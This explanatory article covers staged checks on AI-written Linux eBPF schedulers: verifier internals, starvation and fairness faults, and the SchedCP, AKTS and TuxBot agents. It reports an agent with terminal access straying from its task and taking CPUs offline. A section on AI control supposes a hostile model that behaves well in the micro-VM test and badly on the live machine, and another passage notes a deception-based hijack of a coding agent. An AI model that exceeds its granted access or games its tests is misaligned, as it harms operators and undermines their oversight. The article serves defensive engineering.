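# Checking AI-written Linux kernel code in stages: the eBPF verifier, static analysis for starvation and unfairness, and micro-VM tests

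## Background: kernel code, eBPF schedulers and the faults to look for

The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, and its CPU scheduler decides which program each processor runs at any moment. Since version 6.12, Linux has let users replace this scheduler with small programs of their own, and AI agents (language models that plan a task, write code and operate tools by themselves) have begun to write them. *MorphSched* (2026) describes agents that generate whole schedulers for a given workload. *Towards Agentic OS* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also describes an agent that writes schedulers, but the agent's code goes through three checks before it runs on a live machine. Some of the faults these checks look for can occur in any kernel code. Others are specific to schedulers and can do damage while the machine appears to work.

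### Why a fault in the kernel can stop the machine

The kernel runs with full privileges and controls memory, devices and CPU time. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's glossary entry *eBPF* describes it as the only part of a Linux system with unlimited access to the hardware. All other programs, such as browsers and databases, run in user space, where they can access only their own memory and must go through the kernel for anything else. If a browser crashes, the kernel reclaims its memory and the user can restart it. No lower layer can do this for the kernel. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) stresses that on every operating system, kernel-level code cannot fail and restart as an application can.

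A small fault in kernel code can crash the whole system, while the same fault in an ordinary application would crash only that program. In July 2024, part of a CrowdStrike security component running inside the Windows kernel expected 20 input values, but after an update it tried to read a 21st. The read went past the end of the array that held the values and crashed the system, as CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number of affected devices at 8.5 million, less than one percent of all Windows machines.

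### Adding code to a running kernel with eBPF

*eBPF Documentation* describes the two options people used to have for adding new behavior to the Linux kernel. They could change the kernel's source code, persuade the Linux community to accept the change, and wait several years for the new version to spread. Or they could write a kernel module, which is compiled code that the kernel loads while it runs. No security boundary separates a module from the rest of the kernel, so a bug in the module can corrupt the kernel.

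A company with many servers can also build and install its own modified kernel, but doing so across a fleet takes weeks or months, according to *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues, 2024). On each server, the operator has to stop the running work, boot the new kernel, restart every service and test the result.

eBPF avoids the reboot. The letters go back to "extended Berkeley Packet Filter", but the mechanism now does so much besides filtering network packets that its developers treat the name as a plain word. An eBPF program is a small program in a restricted instruction set that Linux can load into the running kernel. Linux has supported such programs since version 3.18, which came out in December 2014.

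Gbadamosi and colleagues describe how an eBPF program gets from source code to execution. A developer typically writes the program in C, and a compiler translates it into eBPF instructions. A loader, an ordinary program in user space, passes these instructions to the kernel. The kernel's verifier then analyses the program and rejects it unless it can show that the program is safe. If the program passes, the kernel translates it into the processor's machine instructions, so that it runs about as fast as the kernel's built-in code. The loader then attaches it to a hook, a point in the kernel such as the arrival of a network packet, and the kernel runs the program every time execution reaches that point. Loading, replacing or removing the program doesn't require a reboot.

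An eBPF program can call only the kernel functions that the kernel offers to programs of its type. It keeps data between runs in structures called maps, which user-space programs can also read. Loading an eBPF program normally requires administrator-level privileges. *eBPF Documentation* describes the verifier as a safety tool, which checks that a program is safe to run, and not as a security tool that inspects what the program does. A scheduler can therefore pass the verifier and still schedule tasks badly.

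### What a CPU scheduler decides

A scheduler handles tasks, each of which is a running program or one of its threads. A task is either waiting for something, such as data from a disk, or runnable, meaning it could use a CPU right away. ("CPU" here means a single processor core; most machines have several.) A busy machine has more runnable tasks than CPUs, so the tasks have to take turns. Lozi, Lepers and colleagues (2016), in *The Linux Scheduler*, name two key decisions: how long a task may run before it has to make way (its time slice) and which task runs next. With more than one CPU, the scheduler must also decide which CPU each task runs on.

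Linux's default scheduling algorithm for ordinary tasks is EEVDF (Earliest Eligible Virtual Deadline First). It is designed to divide CPU time equally among runnable tasks of the same priority. For each task, it tracks lag, which is the CPU time the task should have had minus the time it got. Suppose two tasks of equal priority share one CPU for 10 milliseconds, and one runs for 6 and the other for 4. Each should have had 5, so the first has a lag of −1 millisecond and the second has a lag of +1. According to *EEVDF Scheduler* in the Linux kernel documentation, EEVDF considers only tasks whose lag is zero or more, computes a deadline for each, and runs the one with the earliest deadline. Tasks with shorter time slices get earlier deadlines, which helps programs that need a quick response.

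EEVDF applies this one rule to every workload, although a web server and an overnight batch of video conversions have different scheduling needs. sched_ext lets users substitute their own scheduler, written as a set of eBPF programs. Each program is a callback, which the kernel runs at a given event, such as a task waking up. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Extensible Scheduler Class*, the only mandatory field is the scheduler's name, and the kernel uses a default behaviour for any callback the author leaves out. Once loaded, the scheduler handles all ordinary tasks on the machine, unless its author has set an option that limits it to tasks that opt in. The kernel returns to its default scheduler if it detects an error or a stalled task, or if an operator presses a special key combination.

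### The path of one waking task

The same documentation includes a minimal first-in, first-out scheduler, which runs tasks in the order they joined the queue. Tasks wait in dispatch queues. Each CPU has a local queue, all CPUs share a global one, and a scheduler can create any number of others. A CPU only runs tasks from its own local queue, so a task must reach a local queue before it can run.

Take a database task on a machine with two CPUs. It has been waiting for the disk, and now its data have arrived.

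1. The kernel calls `select_cpu`. In the minimal scheduler this callback uses a standard kernel function to look for an idle CPU. If there is one, the callback puts the task straight into that CPU's local queue with a default time slice, and the kernel skips the next step. If there is none, the callback still returns a CPU, but the kernel treats the answer as a hint and may run the task elsewhere.
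2. With both CPUs busy, the kernel calls `enqueue`. The minimal scheduler's version has a single line, which puts the task at the end of the global queue.
3. Some milliseconds later one of the CPUs needs a new task, because its current one has gone to sleep or used up its slice. The CPU looks in its local queue first and then in the global queue. When the database task has reached the front, the CPU moves it to its local queue and runs it.
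4. If the CPU finds nothing in either queue, the kernel calls `dispatch`, whose job is to fetch tasks from any queues that the scheduler has made for itself. The minimal scheduler has none, so it does not define this callback. If there is still nothing to run, the CPU carries on with its previous task, provided that task is runnable, and otherwise goes idle.

The verifier can reject even a program this small. The `select_cpu` callback uses a variable to record whether it has found an idle CPU, and a comment in the code warns that the verifier will reject the program unless the variable has a starting value. The verifier requires this even though a human programmer can see that the kernel function fills in the variable before anything reads it.

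Most specialized schedulers need more than first-in, first-out ordering, so they sort tasks into several queues, for instance by urgency. A task in one of these queues normally gets a CPU only after the `dispatch` callback has moved it to a local queue, so a mistake in the `dispatch` logic can leave the task waiting.

### Four things to check

Memory safety means that a program never reads or writes outside the memory it is allowed to access, never uses memory after freeing it, and never treats an arbitrary number as a memory address. CrowdStrike's read of a 21st value was a failure of memory safety. Termination means that every run of the program ends. A scheduler callback that looped forever would hold up its CPU, because the kernel cannot continue until the callback returns. Gbadamosi and colleagues list several other properties that the verifier enforces, including the release of locks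 and borrowed kernel objects, but the work on AI-written schedulers names only memory safety and termination.

A `dispatch` callback can stay within its permitted memory, return within microseconds every time, and still pass over the same task on every call. This is a scheduling fault. Most scheduling faults involve starvation, unfairness or a lack of work conservation. Starvation means that a task that is ready to run never gets a CPU, or doesn't get one within a stated time. Unfairness means that tasks don't receive CPU time in the intended proportions. A scheduler is work-conserving if no CPU is idle while another has tasks waiting.

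A scheduler can keep every CPU busy and still starve a task. Suppose three tasks, A, B and C, share two CPUs, have equal priority and always have work to do. Over 30 milliseconds the CPUs provide 60 milliseconds of running time, so each task should get 20. Now suppose the scheduler has wrongly marked A and B as urgent. Whenever an urgent task uses up its slice, `dispatch` grants it a new one, and `dispatch` fetches C from its queue only if a CPU has no urgent task left to run. A stays on the first CPU and B on the second. Both CPUs are busy the whole time, so work conservation holds, but C never runs. The table compares this schedule with three others.

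| Schedule over 30 ms | A | B | C | Idle CPU time | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three tasks rotate over both CPUs | 20 ms | 20 ms | 20 ms | 0 ms | none |
| A and B keep renewing their slices | 30 ms | 30 ms | 0 ms | 0 ms | starvation of C |
| B gives way to C for a moment | 30 ms | 27 ms | 3 ms | 0 ms | unfairness |
| All three take turns on one CPU | 10 ms | 10 ms | 10 ms | 30 ms | work conservation broken |

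The starved task is also treated unfairly, since it was due 20 milliseconds and got none. An unfairly treated task is not necessarily starved. In the third schedule, C gets far too little time but does run, and whether it counts as starved depends on the stated time limit. C waits up to 27 milliseconds for its turn, which exceeds a limit of 20 milliseconds but is far below a limit of 30 seconds. In the last schedule, no task starves and the shares are exactly equal, but half the machine's capacity is wasted.

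Won's *Scheduling The Multi level Feedback queue* gives the textbook case of starvation, in which a scheduler that always prefers short interactive jobs never runs the long ones if enough short ones arrive. The usual remedy is to move every job to the top queue at regular intervals. Lozi and colleagues illustrate unfairness with a two-CPU machine that has one low-priority thread in the first CPU's queue and ten high-priority threads in the second's. If each CPU runs threads only from its own queue, the low-priority thread gets a whole CPU while the ten high-priority threads share the other.

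Human experts make such mistakes too, and can overlook them for a long time. Lozi and colleagues found four bugs in Linux's own scheduler of the time that broke work conservation, leaving CPUs idle, sometimes for seconds, while tasks waited elsewhere. Very short gaps are normal, for example just after a task wakes up, but these bugs made typical workloads perform 13 to 24% worse. The machines neither crashed nor hung. In one commercial database, each episode lasted a few hundred milliseconds, too short for the standard monitoring tools to catch, so the researchers had to build their own checker to detect CPUs that were idle while tasks waited. Starvation is somewhat easier to notice, because sched_ext has a stall watchdog that removes a scheduler when a runnable task has waited too long. According to the sched_ext project's introduction, *Sched_ext Schedulers and Tools*, the worst a sched_ext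 scheduler can do, kernel bugs aside, is starve some threads until the watchdog removes it.

The fourth thing to check is whether the scheduler behaves correctly when it runs. A scheduler can avoid starvation and share CPU time as intended but still take so long to make decisions that every program slows down, or favour the wrong tasks for the workload. These problems depend on the load and the hardware as well as the code, so finding them requires running the scheduler and measuring its performance.

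New kernel code is safer to run first in a micro-VM than on a live server. A virtual machine is a computer imitated in software, with its own kernel, so a test can crash that kernel without crashing the real machine. A micro-VM is a virtual machine stripped down so that it starts quickly and is easy to discard. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, built one called Firecracker, which has hardly any devices beyond a network card and a disk and starts in about an eighth of a second.

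Zheng and colleagues arrange the checks in this order:

1. The kernel's verifier checks the program for memory safety and termination.
2. A static analysis, which examines the code without running it, looks for scheduling faults such as starvation and unfairness.
3. A test in a micro-VM runs the scheduler and measures whether it behaves correctly and performs well.

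## Choosing how much the agent may change and which checks apply

Zheng and colleagues need three checks because their agent can write a whole scheduler. Other published agents have less freedom and need fewer checks. Some only adjust the numerical settings of a scheduler already in the kernel, and one picks from a short list of policies that the verifier accepted before the agent started. However, an agent with less freedom can do less for workloads that existing schedulers handle badly.

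### Setting parameters

Linux's schedulers have adjustable parameters, such as the shortest time a task may run before another can replace it. *LumOS* (2025), from Columbia University's DAPLab, describes an agent that changes these parameters while the machine is working. The agent reads performance counters, proposes new values and observes the results. *An Expert in Residence* (Liargkovas, Jabrayilov and colleagues, 2025) reports the agent's results on the Completely Fair Scheduler, Linux's default before EEVDF, measured by p99 latency, the response time that 99% of requests stay within. The agent did 5% better than Bayesian optimization, a statistical search method, when each tuned one parameter, and 7.1% better when each tuned two. It did 2.98% better than a human expert.

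This agent loads no code for the verifier to analyse, so the checks apply to the values instead. DAPLab lists checks on units, ranges and consistency between values. The host applies a change provisionally, measures the result, and then commits or reverts it. Operators can also require approval first. *An Expert in Residence* presents the revert step and the approvals as proposals, so its performance figures are not evidence that these safeguards work.

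Settings can each be within their allowed range and still do harm in combination. Liargkovas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *TuxBot*, demonstrated this on Memcached, a program that keeps frequently used data in memory. They let MLOS, a tuner without a language model, adjust eight parameters while Memcached was under heavy load. The p99 latency rose from 1.43 milliseconds after 10 seconds to 68 milliseconds after 25 seconds, because MLOS had combined 50-millisecond time slices with settings that made the CPUs poll the network aggressively. Throughput had dropped by only 7%, so an operator watching only throughput could have missed the problem.

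Later in the same run, MLOS set the minimum CPU frequency above the maximum. A consistency check can catch that, but not the earlier combination, whose settings were consistent but bad for Memcached. Liargkovas and colleagues argue that nobody can list all such combinations by hand, because they are numerous and depend on the hardware and the workload. Their system, TuxBot, relies on a language model to recognise and avoid them. It did better than MLOS but still made mistakes. Excluding the two workloads with the worst failures, performance during tuning was below the default in about 17% of TuxBot's five-second measurement windows, against 29% for MLOS.

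Restoring the old values does not always undo the harm, either. On Xapian, a search engine, the tuners without a language model let a backlog of requests build up, which kept response times high for the rest of the session. A revert step limits the damage only if it happens before a backlog forms.

The agent also needs a way to change the parameters, and giving it a terminal is risky. When Liargkovas and colleagues gave an agent a terminal and a database to tune, it strayed from the task and took CPUs offline, switched the machine's tuning profile and rewrote the disk scheduler's settings. TuxBot's model has no terminal and instead returns a list of proposed values. A separate program on the host rejects anything outside the approved parameters and ranges, then writes the rest. If a write fails, the previous configuration stays in place. The program restores the original settings when the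 session ends.

An agent that can only change parameters can't add a scheduling rule that the kernel's developers did not provide. If the existing scheduler has no setting for what the workload needs, the agent can only search for the best values of the settings that exist.

### Picking a policy that the verifier has already accepted

*AKTS* (Khodabandehlou and Alizadeh, 2026) lets the agent switch between whole policies but not write them. Each policy is an eBPF program that decides which CPU a waking task should use. People write the policies in advance, and the verifier analyses them when the scheduler loads. The loader then puts the accepted policies into numbered slots in a kernel array.

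A small eBPF program, the dispatcher, runs each time the kernel calls `select_cpu`. It reads one integer from a map and jumps to the policy in the slot with that number. The agent's only action is to write the integer. If the slot is empty or the number is out of range, the jump fails and the dispatcher carries on to its next instruction, which calls the kernel's standard function for choosing a CPU.

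Switching took a median of 920 nanoseconds. It averaged 931 nanoseconds, compared with 1,123 for writing a single scheduler parameter. These times exclude the agent's decision, which took 13.5 milliseconds with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model.

When Khodabandehlou and Alizadeh asked that model to choose between policies 0 and 1, 16 of its 48 answers were invalid, mostly "3" and in one case "0.3". To see how an invalid choice affects a running scheduler, they pointed the dispatcher at an empty slot. All 60,217 calls went to the standard function, every test program finished its work, and the kernel logged no crash.

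With a stronger prompt, three models of up to 3 billion parameters always gave a valid index, but each gave the same index whether the load was high or low, so they did no better than chance. The main performance test therefore switched policies according to the known timing of the load, without using a model to choose. The machine was running a language-model server alongside background work. During bursts of requests, the median wait for the first word of a reply was 229 milliseconds with switching, compared with 226 under a policy built for quick responses and 358 under one built for throughput. Switching also completed 97% as much background work as the throughput policy. An agent would have to recognise the bursts by itself to match these results.

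The array protects the kernel from an invalid choice, but not from a flawed policy that passed the checks. Khodabandehlou and Alizadeh call the policies verified because the kernel's verifier accepted them, but an accepted policy could still starve tasks. They describe no analysis for starvation and no micro-VM test, although a fixed library is easy to test thoroughly because all the testing can happen before the agent starts. With a fixed library, however, the agent can't respond to a workload that none of the policies suits until someone writes and loads a new one.

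### Writing new code

Zheng and colleagues built SchedCP, which removes that limit. MorphSched removes it too, and its agent builds, loads and benchmarks each scheduler it writes. SchedCP has the more elaborate checks, and its designers began by finding out what an agent does without any checks.

Zheng and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, an empty folder, full permissions and the instruction to write a first-in, first-out scheduler in eBPF. This is a small task, since the minimal scheduler in the kernel's documentation is short. One of three attempts succeeded. One failed attempt ended in pseudo-code after 6 minutes, and the other produced a tool for observing the scheduler instead of a scheduler. The successful attempt took 33 minutes and 221 calls to the language model, and cost about $6. Zheng and colleagues estimate that an expert would need 5 minutes. The resulting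 scheduler was slower than EEVDF on some workloads. The agent also needed administrator rights throughout and could have crashed the machine while testing.

SchedCP separates the agent from the software that interacts with the kernel. The agent decides what to optimize. A layer called the control plane measures the workload, stores schedulers, checks submissions and installs the ones that pass. The agent uses this layer through a fixed set of tools and has no administrator rights. Once the kernel has loaded a scheduler, no language model takes part in individual scheduling decisions.

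The agent's work is split among four specialised sub-agents:

- The observation agent profiles the workload. For a large compilation, it might report many short processes that depend on one another, and a goal of finishing the whole job sooner.
- The planning agent searches the library of stored schedulers. If it finds a good match, it only sets that scheduler's parameters. If the match is partial, it modifies the code, and if nothing fits, it plans a new scheduler.
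- The execution agent writes the code or configuration and submits it for checking. When a check fails, it reads the result and revises its work or gives up.
- The learning agent records how the scheduler performed, including failures, so that later attempts can use the results.

SchedCP lets its agent choose how much to change, and the agent writes a scheduler from scratch only as a last resort. According to the paper, configurations go through the same checks as code.

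A service called the Execution Verifier runs the three checks. It issues a signed deployment token to each scheduler that passes all three, and the signature shows that the token came from the service. The token permits a canary deployment, in which the scheduler runs under observation on a small part of the live system. If performance drops, an automatic circuit breaker restores the last scheduler known to work.

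### What SchedCP achieved

Zheng and colleagues tested SchedCP with Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, and averaged three runs for each case. In two of the tests, compiling the Linux kernel and running a scheduler benchmark called schbench, the agent only selected and configured existing schedulers.

| Test | EEVDF | Agent's first choice | After three rounds of refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel compilation, total time | 13.57 s | 8.31 s | about 7.6 s |
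| schbench, p99 latency | 40.3 ms | 46.1 ms | 19.1 ms |
| schbench, requests per second | 910 | 741 | 1,452 |

The compilation ran 1.79 times as fast as under EEVDF. This is the paper's headline result, and it is evidence that an agent can choose well among schedulers that people wrote. But on schbench, the agent's first choice was worse than EEVDF on both measures, and the agent found a better scheduler only after seeing the results. A single choice by an agent therefore isn't a safe basis for deployment, even when the scheduler itself is well tested.

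AI-written code produced a smaller gain. The third test used eight batch workloads, such as file compression and video conversion, on a machine with eight CPUs. Each workload had 39 short tasks and one much longer one. The agent recognised the pattern every time and wrote a scheduler that runs the longest task first, a policy that was not in the library. Total processing time fell by 20% on average.

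For example, suppose a batch has 39 short tasks that each need 1 second of CPU time and one long task that needs 10. If eight CPUs divide their time equally among all 40 tasks, the short tasks finish after 5 seconds, but the long one needs another 9, so the batch takes 14. If the long task gets a CPU to itself from the start, it finishes after 10 seconds, and the other seven CPUs complete the short tasks in under 6. A check for unfairness needs to be given the shares the author intended, or it will reject a scheduler like this one, which deliberately divides CPU time unequally.

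At August 2025 prices, producing a scheduler with SchedCP took 2.5 minutes and about $0.50 per iteration, compared with 33 minutes and $6 for the unaided agent. The comparison is rough because the unaided agent's figures come from one successful attempt at a different task. The choice of model also mattered, as Claude Sonnet, a smaller model, could not classify all eight batch workloads correctly.

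### What the paper leaves out

All of these results concern speed and cost. Zheng and colleagues don't give the rules their static analysis applies, so a reader can't tell which forms of starvation it would find. They also don't describe the micro-VM's configuration, the tests that run in it, or the criteria for passing. The agent produced a working scheduler or configuration in every experiment, but the paper doesn't report how many submissions failed along the way, how many faults each stage caught, or whether the second and third stages ever stopped something the verifier had let through.

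The project's public description covers less than the paper. eunomia-bpf's *SchedCP*, a page last updated in October 2025, calls the software experimental and lists seven tools. They start and stop schedulers, monitor the system and keep records of workloads, and one, `create_and_verify_scheduler`, builds new schedulers from source code. The list includes no separate tool for starvation analysis, micro-VM tests, deployment tokens or canary releases, though a tool with a more general name could perform some of these functions. The user also has to supply the machine's administrator password during setup. The agent never has administrator rights in the paper's design, but whether that holds in the released software depends on how the tools protect the password.

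### Whether different checks find the same faults

SchedCP's results don't include counts for each stage, so they can't show whether three checks catch more than one would. Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) measured something similar for ordinary C++ programs in *The Illusion of Safety*. They collected 8,918 solutions to programming-contest problems, 1,695 written by people and the rest by three openly available language models.

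Two of the study's checks, sanitizers and a bounded model checker, look for overlapping kinds of fault, such as memory errors and arithmetic overflow. Sanitizers add checks to a program as it is compiled, and these report faults that happen during a run. A bounded model checker translates the code into logical formulas and, without running it, searches for any input that would cause a fault. It follows each loop for only a limited number of iterations, ten in this study.

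Of the 4,962 programs that could run on at least one test input, the sanitizers flagged 657 and the model checker flagged 1,280. Only 120 programs were flagged by both. One program miscalculated when its input was the lowest number the variable could hold. The model checker found this error, but the sanitizers missed it because no test used that input. In another program, a counter overflowed after about two billion iterations of a loop. The sanitizers caught this on large inputs, but the model checker stopped after ten iterations and reported no fault.

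The overlap is small partly because many analyses didn't finish. The model checker missed 537 programs that the sanitizers flagged, but in 438 of those cases it ran out of time, failed to read the code or stopped with an error. Some of the model checker's findings also rely on inputs that the contest rules exclude. But even when the model checker reached a verdict, the two methods seldom flagged the same programs.

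The comparison between AI and human authors also depended on the check. The sanitizers flagged 9.3% of the AI-written programs that compiled and 2.6% of the human-written ones, but the model checker flagged a slightly larger share of the human-written programs than of the AI-written ones. Ordinary tests could not replace either method. Of the 764 AI-written programs that passed every test, 14 still triggered a sanitizer, as did 27 of the 748 human-written ones.

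Mahmud and colleagues studied short contest solutions, not kernel code, and they make no claim about the most capable models. The kernel's verifier also treats undecided cases differently. It rejects the program, so an unfinished analysis leads to a false rejection rather than a missed fault. SchedCP's later stages check mainly for scheduling faults, so they overlap less with the first stage than the two C++ methods do with each other. The study supports using more than one method, but it gives no estimate of how many faults SchedCP's combination would catch.

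### Careless and hostile authors

How much protection a set of checks gives also depends on the code author's intent. Zheng and colleagues treat AI agents as "potentially non-cautious actors" and design the tools so that a mistake can't easily become a catastrophe. Khodabandehlou and Alizadeh likewise plan for mistakes, testing what happens when a model gives a senseless answer. Liargkovas and colleagues worry mostly about confident mistakes, though they also cite an incident in which an outsider used deception to hijack Google's Gemini command-line agent and get code executed.

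Research on AI control makes the harsher assumption that the model may be trying to get harmful code past its checks. A test that catches most accidental faults removes most of the danger from a careless author, but a hostile author can look for the faults that the test misses. For example, it could write a scheduler that behaves well in the micro-VM and badly on the live machine. A high success rate against accidental faults is therefore weak evidence that a hostile model's code is safe.

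Limits on the agent's freedom help whether the agent is careless or trying to cause harm. An agent that chooses from an array of policies can at worst pick the most harmful one at the worst moments. An agent that sets parameters can pick the worst permitted combination, which may be very bad. MLOS, for example, raised Memcached's p99 latency 47-fold by accident. An agent that writes code can do anything that the checks fail to catch. The published experiments on SchedCP and AKTS include no agent trying to cause harm, so their results apply only to careless agents.

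## Running the verifier: memory safety and termination

The kernel runs the verifier every time an eBPF program loads, so an AI-written scheduler has to pass it whatever other checks a team uses. The verifier's purpose is narrow. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) describes eBPF safety as preventing programming errors that could crash or hang the kernel.

The verifier checks a program without running it. It goes through the compiled instructions and calculates what each one could do for any input the kernel might supply. In sched_ext, each callback is a separate eBPF program, so the verifier analyses `select_cpu`, `enqueue` and `dispatch` one at a time.

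### The passes in order

Gbadamosi and colleagues divide the process into four passes, based on Linux 6.7:

1. The control-flow check follows every possible jump, starting from the program's first instruction. It rejects a program that contains instructions no path can reach, or one in which execution could run off the end of one function into the next. It also marks pruning points, the places where the verifier will later save its results for comparison.
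2. Path exploration simulates the program instruction by instruction. It uses ranges of possible values, because the actual values don't exist until the program runs. At a branch that could go either way, the verifier explores one side and puts the other on a list for later. The memory checks happen in this pass.
3. The rewriting pass deletes instructions that the simulation never reached, and replaces some function calls with a few instructions that do the same work. Mohan, in *Merge branch 'bpf-inline-the-numeric-open-coded-iterator-kfuncs'*, describes a change of this kind that removes a function call from every iteration of a common type of loop.
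4. The just-in-time compiler translates the result into the processor's own instructions.

The kernel rewrites and translates the program after the safety analysis, so the processor runs slightly different code from the code that the verifier analysed. The running program is safe only if these two steps are also correct. They also add some run-time protection. The Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A* explains that division needs a run-time check for a zero divisor. If a program reads through a pointer of a type that the verifier treats as untrusted, and the address is invalid, the program receives zeros and the kernel keeps running.

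### What the verifier records for each register

An eBPF program has eleven 64-bit registers, r0 to r10, and 512 bytes of stack for data that doesn't fit in them. The verifier keeps a record for every register and stack slot, and updates these records after each instruction it simulates.

According to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier*, r1 initially points to the context (the data the kernel passes to the program), and r10 points to the stack. The other registers start empty, and the verifier rejects a program that reads one before writing to it. After a call to a kernel function, r0 holds the function's result, and r1 to r5 become unreadable.

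Each record includes the register's type, which is either empty, a plain number, or a pointer to a particular kind of memory, such as the stack or a map entry. The type determines what the program may do with the register next. A program can read or write memory only through a pointer, and adding two pointers produces a plain number, so an agent's code can't calculate an arbitrary address and write to it.

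For a plain number, the verifier records the smallest and largest value it could have, both as a signed number and as an unsigned one. It keeps both intervals because programs can compare values either way, and the same 64 bits can represent different numbers. If all 64 bits are 1, for example, they represent −1 in signed arithmetic and 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 in unsigned arithmetic. The verifier also uses each interval to narrow the other. If a program checks that a value is below 8 as an unsigned number and above 4 as a signed number, both intervals become 5 to 7. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a pre-release version of Linux 7.1 in which the verifier also keeps both intervals for the lower 32 bits of each register, making four in all.

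The verifier uses tristate numbers, which record each bit as 0, 1 or unknown, to express facts that an interval can't, such as that a number is even or a multiple of 8. For example, the tristate number 01x0 stands for binary 0100 or 0110, which are 4 and 6, whereas an interval from 4 to 6 would also include 5. When a program reads one byte from memory into a register, the upper 56 bits are 0 and the lower 8 are unknown. If the program then sets one of those 8 bits to 1, the verifier records that bit as 1. Adding 1 afterwards could carry through all 8 bits and into the next one, so the verifier treats the lowest 9 bits as unknown.

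The tristate number and the interval can each tighten the other. For example, combining an interval of 2 to 6 with 01x0 narrows the interval to 4 to 6. The result can still be wider than necessary. Vishwanathan and colleagues give the example of a value with an interval of 10 to 14 and the tristate number 1x0x, which allows 8, 9, 12 and 13. Only 12 and 13 satisfy both, but the verifier arrives at 10 to 13. A range that is too wide can make the verifier reject a safe program, but it can't make it accept an unsafe one, because the range still includes every value that could occur.

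In April 2026, kernel developers replaced the separate minimums and maximums that the verifier used to store intervals with "circular numbers" (*History log of /linux/kernel/bpf/cnum_defs.h*, 2026). A kernel source file from Meta (2026) explains the idea with a clock face. Zero is at 12 o'clock, and the unsigned numbers run clockwise. The signed numbers occupy the same circle, with positive numbers on the right half and negative numbers on the left. A single arc can therefore represent a range in both signed and unsigned arithmetic.

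### An array with 16 entries

Suppose a scheduler has 16 priority levels and keeps an 8-byte counter for each in an array. The array occupies 128 bytes, numbered 0 to 127 in the table below. Counter `i` starts at byte 8 × `i`. A callback gets `i` from a map, as an unsigned 32-bit number, and reads the corresponding counter.

The verifier has no information about the contents of the map, so `i` could be anything from 0 to 4,294,967,295. The read could start more than 34 billion bytes past the beginning of the array, so the verifier rejects the program, even if every program that writes to the map stores only small numbers there.

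The agent can fix this with a test:

```c
if (i > 15)
        return;
count = counters[i];
```

At the `if`, the verifier splits the simulation in two. On one side, `i` is at least 16 and the callback returns without reading. On the other side, the interval for `i` is 0 to 15. Multiplying by 8 gives a starting byte between 0 and 120, and the last three bits of the tristate number are 0, so the read always starts at a multiple of 8. The last byte the callback can read is 120 + 7 = 127, which is the last byte of the array, so the verifier accepts the read.

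Small changes to the test change the outcome:

| Test before the read | Interval of `i` | Bytes the read could reach | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 to 4,294,967,295 | 0 to 34,359,738,367 | rejected |
| return if `i` > 16 | 0 to 16 | 0 to 135 | rejected |
| return if `i` > 15 | 0 to 15 | 0 to 127 | accepted |
| return if `i` > 15, with `i` signed | −2,147,483,648 to 15 | −17,179,869,184 to 127 | rejected |

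The test in the second row is off by one, so the program could read a 17th value from an array of 16. CrowdStrike's component had the same kind of bug and read a 21st value from an array of 20. The test in the last row doesn't rule out negative values, which a signed number can hold, and a negative index points to memory before the start of the array.

### Skipping paths that add nothing new

Exploring every path would soon become impossible, because each branch can double the number of paths. A program with 20 branches in a row could have 1,048,576 paths. The verifier avoids most of this work by pruning paths that an earlier analysis already covers. It saves its records at pruning points, and when it reaches the same point by another path, it checks the new situation against the saved records.

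*Making Sense of State Pruning* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2025) demonstrates this on a six-instruction program. Instruction 2 is a branch that either continues to instruction 3 or jumps to instruction 4.

1. The verifier simulates instructions 1 to 6 in order. It saves its records at instructions 2 and 4, which are pruning points, and notes that it still has to explore the jump.
2. It goes back to the jump and arrives at instruction 4 for the second time.
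3. It compares its current records with the ones it saved there. If the saved records cover the current ones, the verifier stops, because it has already found the rest of the program safe.

The verifier has simulated six instructions instead of nine. A saved record covers the current one if it allows every value the current one allows. Suppose r1 could be anything from 0 to 10 on the earlier visit and is now exactly 0. The earlier analysis included 0, so there is nothing left to check. If r1 could now be as high as 20, the verifier would have to continue, because the earlier analysis did not check values from 11 to 20, which might cause an error.

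Program states would rarely match if the verifier compared every register exactly, so it skips registers whose current values won't be read again. In one example from the Linux kernel documentation, two paths meet with r0 equal to 1 on one and 0 on the other. The next instruction overwrites r0, so the verifier can ignore the difference and prune. It also ignores the exact value of a number if no safety check depends on it. Kernel developers have reworked this part of the verifier several times, most recently in versions 6.15 and 6.18, because pruning is the main way to make analyzing larger programs practical.

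The verifier can also spend time analyzing paths that no real run could take. Suppose a register's interval is 0 to 15, its tristate number shows that the value is exactly 15, and the program branches on whether the value is at most 10. The "at most 10" branch is impossible, but Vishwanathan and colleagues report that an older version of the verifier checked only the interval and still explored that branch. They built a quick test that detects such contradictions across all five records and drops the path, which increases analysis time by 1.48% on average. The mainline kernel has adopted the test's core operation.

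### The other checks

A lookup in a map returns a pointer to the entry, or null if the entry doesn't exist. The verifier gives the result a type meaning "map value or null" and rejects any read or write through it until the program has compared it with null. After that check, the program can use the pointer only in the branch where it isn't null. One of the faulty programs in the kernel documentation checks for null correctly but then writes through the pointer in both branches. The verifier accepts the write in the non-null branch but rejects the whole program because of the write in the other.

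A program may read a part of its stack only after writing to that part. The minimal scheduler in the kernel documentation therefore has to initialize its idle-CPU variable before passing the variable's address to `scx_bpf_select_cpu_dfl`, the kernel function that fills it in.

The verifier analyses the eBPF program but not the kernel functions it calls, so it can't take into account what those functions do. For each call, it checks the arguments against a list of permitted types and gives r0 the type of the result. An agent that writes ordinary C will often leave out a variable's starting value, and repairing the program after the verifier rejects it is a separate task.

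The verifier also checks the following:

- Locks and references. A lock prevents two CPUs from changing the same data at once, and a reference keeps a kernel object in memory while a program uses it. The verifier gives every acquired lock or reference a number and rejects the program if any path ends without releasing it. In Linux 6.7, a program may hold only one spin lock at a time, so two programs can't each hold a lock that the other is waiting for. daroc (2025), in *Is BPF just a worse version of WebAssembly?*, adds that a program may not go to sleep while holding a lock.
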